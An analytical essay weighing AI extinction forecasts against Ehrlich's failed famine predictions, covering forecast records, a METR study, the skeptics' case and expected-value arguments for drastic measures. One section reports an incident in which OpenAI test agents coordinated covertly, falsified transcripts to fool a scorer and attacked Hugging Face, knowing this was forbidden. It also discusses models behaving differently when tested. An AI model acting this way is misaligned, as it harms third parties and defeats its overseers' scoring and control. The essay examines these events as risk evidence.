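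The essay gets some of the history wrong. It traces forced sterilization in India to Ehrlich's ideas, though the program there began long before his book. It is right that the famines he predicted never came, but that failed forecast is, by itself, little evidence about AI. The comparison is useful only if the two forecasts share a weakness, so it helps to know where Ehrlich went wrong.

### Where the famine forecast failed

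Ehrlich was fairly good at predicting population growth, which demographers could measure. The doubling he expected in about 37 years took about 43.

To predict mass starvation from population growth, he had to assume that harvests would not keep up for long and that parents would keep having large families unless governments intervened. Nobody had measured either of those things. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, as farmers planted new varieties and used more fertilizer and irrigation. The world now has roughly a quarter more food per person than in 1968. Women had about five children each on average then and have fewer than 2.5 now, and fertility fell in many countries that never forced people to have fewer children.

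Famines in the 1970s probably killed a few million people, not hundreds of millions. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, when it suffered a famine, than in the years just before and after. Floods had left farm laborers without wages, so they couldn't afford rice. Even a correct forecast of food per person would have been a poor guide to who would starve.

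The forecast was also a poor argument for coercion on Ehrlich's own terms, since he thought it was too late to prevent the famines of the 1970s. Preventing births in India in 1977 would have saved very little food by 1980, because young children eat little. Sterilization could reduce hunger only decades later, and by then harvests and family sizes could have changed.

In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. The world's population grew by about 800 million, but all five metals became cheaper after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576. Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most ten-year periods of the twentieth century, so it is a weak test of scarcity forecasts, though people often treat it as conclusive.

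### Forecasts about AI that people can check

People can measure the growth of AI's abilities, but the forecast of extinction also relies on an assumption they can't measure, that human control and defenses will fail to keep up.

Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger and still be right. That seems fair. The failed prediction is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's confidence, but a much weaker reason to dismiss arguments that other people can check.

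Pessimists Archive also quotes him giving children conceived in 2022 only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Most of those children will start kindergarten in 2028, so it's too early to judge the prediction, and its wording may be too vague to ever judge it.

The essay asks for a date by which Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong. His coauthor Nate Soares has come close to giving one. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that his view of AI is correct, and that the view implies a 60% chance of extinction by 2036. If people are still around then, your confidence in the view should fall to

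(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%.

So survival would count against him without refuting him. It would count for much less if governments had halted AI in the meantime, and for much more if companies had built superintelligence and nothing terrible had happened. (Nobody will ever be around to record a correct forecast of extinction, so a long list of failed ones was guaranteed.)

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to score, and people who expected fast progress have done well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the length of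 software tasks that AI could complete, and by early March the forecast already looked too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

The AI Futures Project erred the other way, predicting progress that was too fast, though not embarrassingly so. Its scenario *AI 2027* described AI reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numbers for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%.

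This is a much better record than Pessimists Archive expected in 2023, when it doubted that superintelligence was anywhere close. But Ehrlich was also right about population growth, the trend he could measure. A good forecast of AI's abilities, like his forecast of growth, is not enough to show that mass death will follow.

### The November 2026 forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted on November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They use the term, roughly, for AI good enough at research that a company would rather rely entirely on it than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks.

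Their main reason was a study of Anthropic by METR, an organization that independently tests AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks on it, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The study scored models on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 they had gained about 29 a year, or 1.9 times as fast. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

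METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the forecasters' estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives progress only 1.08 times as fast. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence for this.

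Lifland and his coauthors used several methods.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July to September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each gain in ability speeds up software research | July to December 2027 |
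| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| The project's full model, fitted to the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The dates agree well, but the methods are far from independent, since several use data from the same company. The forecast has also changed a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and admitted "huge weaknesses" in their original method. At that time, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, their most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup they inferred from METR's study three months later.

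They deserve credit for publishing their misses and changing their minds, which Ehrlich was slow to do. But a forecast that one report can shift this much could shift back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He still thinks a plan that needs more time than that is a bad one, which seems right even if the chance is only 20%.

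### What the agents did at Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence of how current systems go wrong comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym when hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

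Some of the hacking problems had accidentally been made impossible to solve. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages in the system they used to install software, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents joined this message board. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that would prove a successful hack, but they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any code obtained improperly.

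They therefore tried to fool the scorer. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others risked their own chances of passing to run experiments whose results would help the group. At least 96 agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only in small tests. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. The agents recognized that this was unethical and outside their task, but went ahead. OpenAI's scorer didn't check transcripts, so the codes the agents already had would have been enough to pass.

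Anyone who had predicted the Hugging Face attack in 2023 would have sounded alarmist. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. METR has documented dozens of other such incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

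Still, wherever METR saw the agents reason about falsifying transcripts, they were trying to get a passing grade by tricking the scoring program, not people. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. They also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts, and OpenAI could redact the report.

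### Do AI systems behave differently during tests?

We learn little from a safety test if the system behaves differently when nobody is testing it. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave several models a mixture of test questions and real conversations and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The same year, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

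These models are old now, and more capable ones are probably better at recognizing a test. The experiments show that good test results are weaker evidence of safety than they look, which should worry a company that plans to rely on them. The experiments don't show that any model is secretly dangerous.

### The missing step to extinction

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's argument that AI won't stop improving at the human level, that a superintelligence would pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal.

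Computers already far exceed the best people at chess and Go, and if the November forecast is right, the first step looks close. The Hugging Face agents are some evidence for the next two steps, since they worked hard for days towards something nobody had asked for. There is almost no direct evidence for the last step. In the days that METR studied, hundreds of agents failed to find a general way to fool one scoring program. Defeating every government, or keeping power stations running after their operators are dead, would be far harder.

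A superintelligence would by definition be far more capable than those agents, so their failures aren't very reassuring either. The famine forecasts were easier to check. Anyone who doubted Ehrlich in 1970 could look up the wheat harvest, and food shortages would have appeared in some places before others. If MIRI is right that humanity might not survive the first failure, no comparable data will exist until it's too late to use them.

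### What surveys of experts say

Surveys can't fill this gap, because the experts haven't seen a superintelligence either. In late 2023, before most of the events described here, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, only about 15% of those it invited. It asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others about the narrower case in which this happens because people can't control AI, and the median was 10%. The narrower case can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so these answers probably weren't careful calculations.

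In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and superforecasters debate for months how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert ended up at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Todd's finding that superforecasters underestimated AI progress is a reason to trust the lower figure less, but it doesn't justify any particular higher one.

Individual estimates are no firmer. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as saying he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. They also quote him as saying he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%.

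### The skeptics' case

Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and complains that they offer thought experiments. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is more cautious and treats their case as unsettled.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that no evidence seems to count against the theory. They founded a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the question, but it's a good objection. Believers take an AI's misbehavior as confirmation, and if it behaves well, they can answer that it's too weak to matter or knows it's in a test. Other critics point out that modern AI works quite differently from anything Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, yet his conclusion hasn't changed. His defenders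 can reply that the argument applies to any system very good at pursuing goals, but then the details of how companies train today's models can't add much support.

In September 2026, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) looked back at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a year after the book came out. Their list of the year's events includes Anthropic's Mythos and the OpenAI agents, which had begun breaking loose in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The list is impressive, and most skeptics did not see these events coming. But authors who review their own book will naturally remember the events that support it. The list would be stronger evidence if they had said beforehand which events would make them less worried.

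The best-known alternative is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity did, over decades, because people have to build products, change how they work and rewrite rules before an invention has much effect. In their view, even a very capable system has only the power that people give it, and companies can limit its access, monitor it and shut it off. They also argue that a system that misread its instructions badly enough to destroy the world would fail at many smaller tasks first, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important.

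The Hugging Face attack supports them in one way. The agents got out through an ordinary weakness, a shared system that didn't keep its users apart. Better security might well have stopped them, but one of the world's leading AI companies had left that weakness in place. The agents also understood their instructions and knew that the attack wasn't allowed, so their success at smaller tasks didn't guarantee that they would stay within their limits.

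The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that people adopt AI much faster than they adopted electricity, and that an AI able to do research could speed up progress without waiting for the rest of the economy. Later that year Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with some of the project's forecasters. Both sides agreed that the world would not be normal at all if AI able to do nearly everything people can do arrived within a decade, but they still disagreed about whether it would arrive. If the November 2026 forecast comes true, Narayanan and Kapoor will have lost most of that argument. However, most of the tests in METR's index have clear goals and checkable answers, which a lot of real work lacks.

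### How much risk would justify a drastic measure?

One reader of *Pausing AI developments isn’t enough* thought the whole dispute depended on probabilities. The reader wrote that nearly everyone would call Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were about 1%, and would join a crusade against AI if it were 50%.

The expected number of lives a measure saves is the number of people at risk, times the chance of the disaster, times the share of that chance the measure removes. For a measure that removes a tenth of a 1% risk to 8 billion people, that is

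8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 8,000,000.

| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved by removing a tenth of it |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 400 million |
| 10% | 80 million |
| 1% | 8 million |
| 0.01% | 80,000 |

A 1% risk is enough to take seriously, but what it justifies depends on the harm the response would do. Suppose a halt delays new medicines that would have prevented 1% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths in a year. The halt then leads to 600,000 deaths. It is justified if the risk of extinction is 1% but not if the risk is 0.01%, with the break-even point at about 0.075%.

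Suppose an airstrike would also remove a tenth of the risk, but has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people. The expected death toll is 10 million, so the airstrike would do more harm than good unless the risk of extinction were above 1.25%. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the halt would do more good than harm but the airstrike would not. At the researchers' 5%, both would. The reader was therefore wrong to judge all the proposals together. A tenth is a generous guess for how much risk either measure would remove, especially a single airstrike.

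This kind of calculation has a more serious problem. Suppose an Indian official in 1976 had believed that there was a 90% chance of famine killing 200 million people, and that sterilization would remove a tenth of that risk. The expected saving would have been 18 million lives, which seems to outweigh even the 8.1 million operations that followed. The arithmetic would have been correct, but the policy would still have been terrible, because the official would have based the 90% figure on an untested assumption about food and treated other people's bodies as something he could trade.

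### Why future people can't settle the question

The problem gets much worse if the calculation includes everyone who might ever live. In 2013 Bostrom suggested that Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future lives. On that figure, a measure that lowered the risk of extinction by one chance in 100 million would save

10^16 × 10^-8 = 100 million

expected lives. It would then seem right to kill 99 million people to get it. Almost any atrocity would pass, as long as someone could tell a story in which it made extinction very slightly less likely.

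No one can measure a change in risk of one in 100 million, or even tell whether a war or a worldwide surveillance system would lower the risk by that much or raise it. Someone who feared that a halt would lead to permanent tyranny could use the same figures to demand that AI companies go faster. When the number of lives is this large, the choice of policy depends entirely on an invented estimate of whether it would raise or lower the risk.

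Future generations still matter, and the loss of everyone's descendants would be a huge part of what made extinction terrible. But the case for limits on AI doesn't depend on them. If the risk of extinction is anywhere near 1%, the danger to the 8 billion people alive today is enough to justify a halt that causes fewer than a million deaths. If the risk is far below that, multiplying it by 10^16 only hides how little anyone knows about it.

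A better rule would be to disregard any claimed reduction in risk that is smaller than the likely error in estimating it. Anyone proposing a measure would have to give evidence that it would make people safer on balance, including evidence about how the other side would respond. Measures that do more harm or are harder to undo should require stronger evidence. The Hugging Face attack could be enough to justify a short halt to one company's training while investigators find out what happened. A general forecast about AI should never be enough to justify an airstrike. A government would need specific evidence that the targeted project was close to building something lethal and that nothing milder would stop it.

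Governments could also say in advance what evidence would change their minds. A law that halted some kinds of training could list the results that would end or extend the halt, such as whether models still falsify records when they have no sign of being tested. Forecasters could date their predictions, as the AI Futures Project does, and officials could give less weight to those whose predictions kept proving wrong.

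The best argument for acting early with measures that kill nobody is that waiting for specific evidence could mean acting too late. But governments also need to notice when a forecast is failing. By April 1976, when India's government announced its new population policy, more than half of the 1970s had passed without the famines Ehrlich had predicted, and the country had just brought in a record grain harvest.
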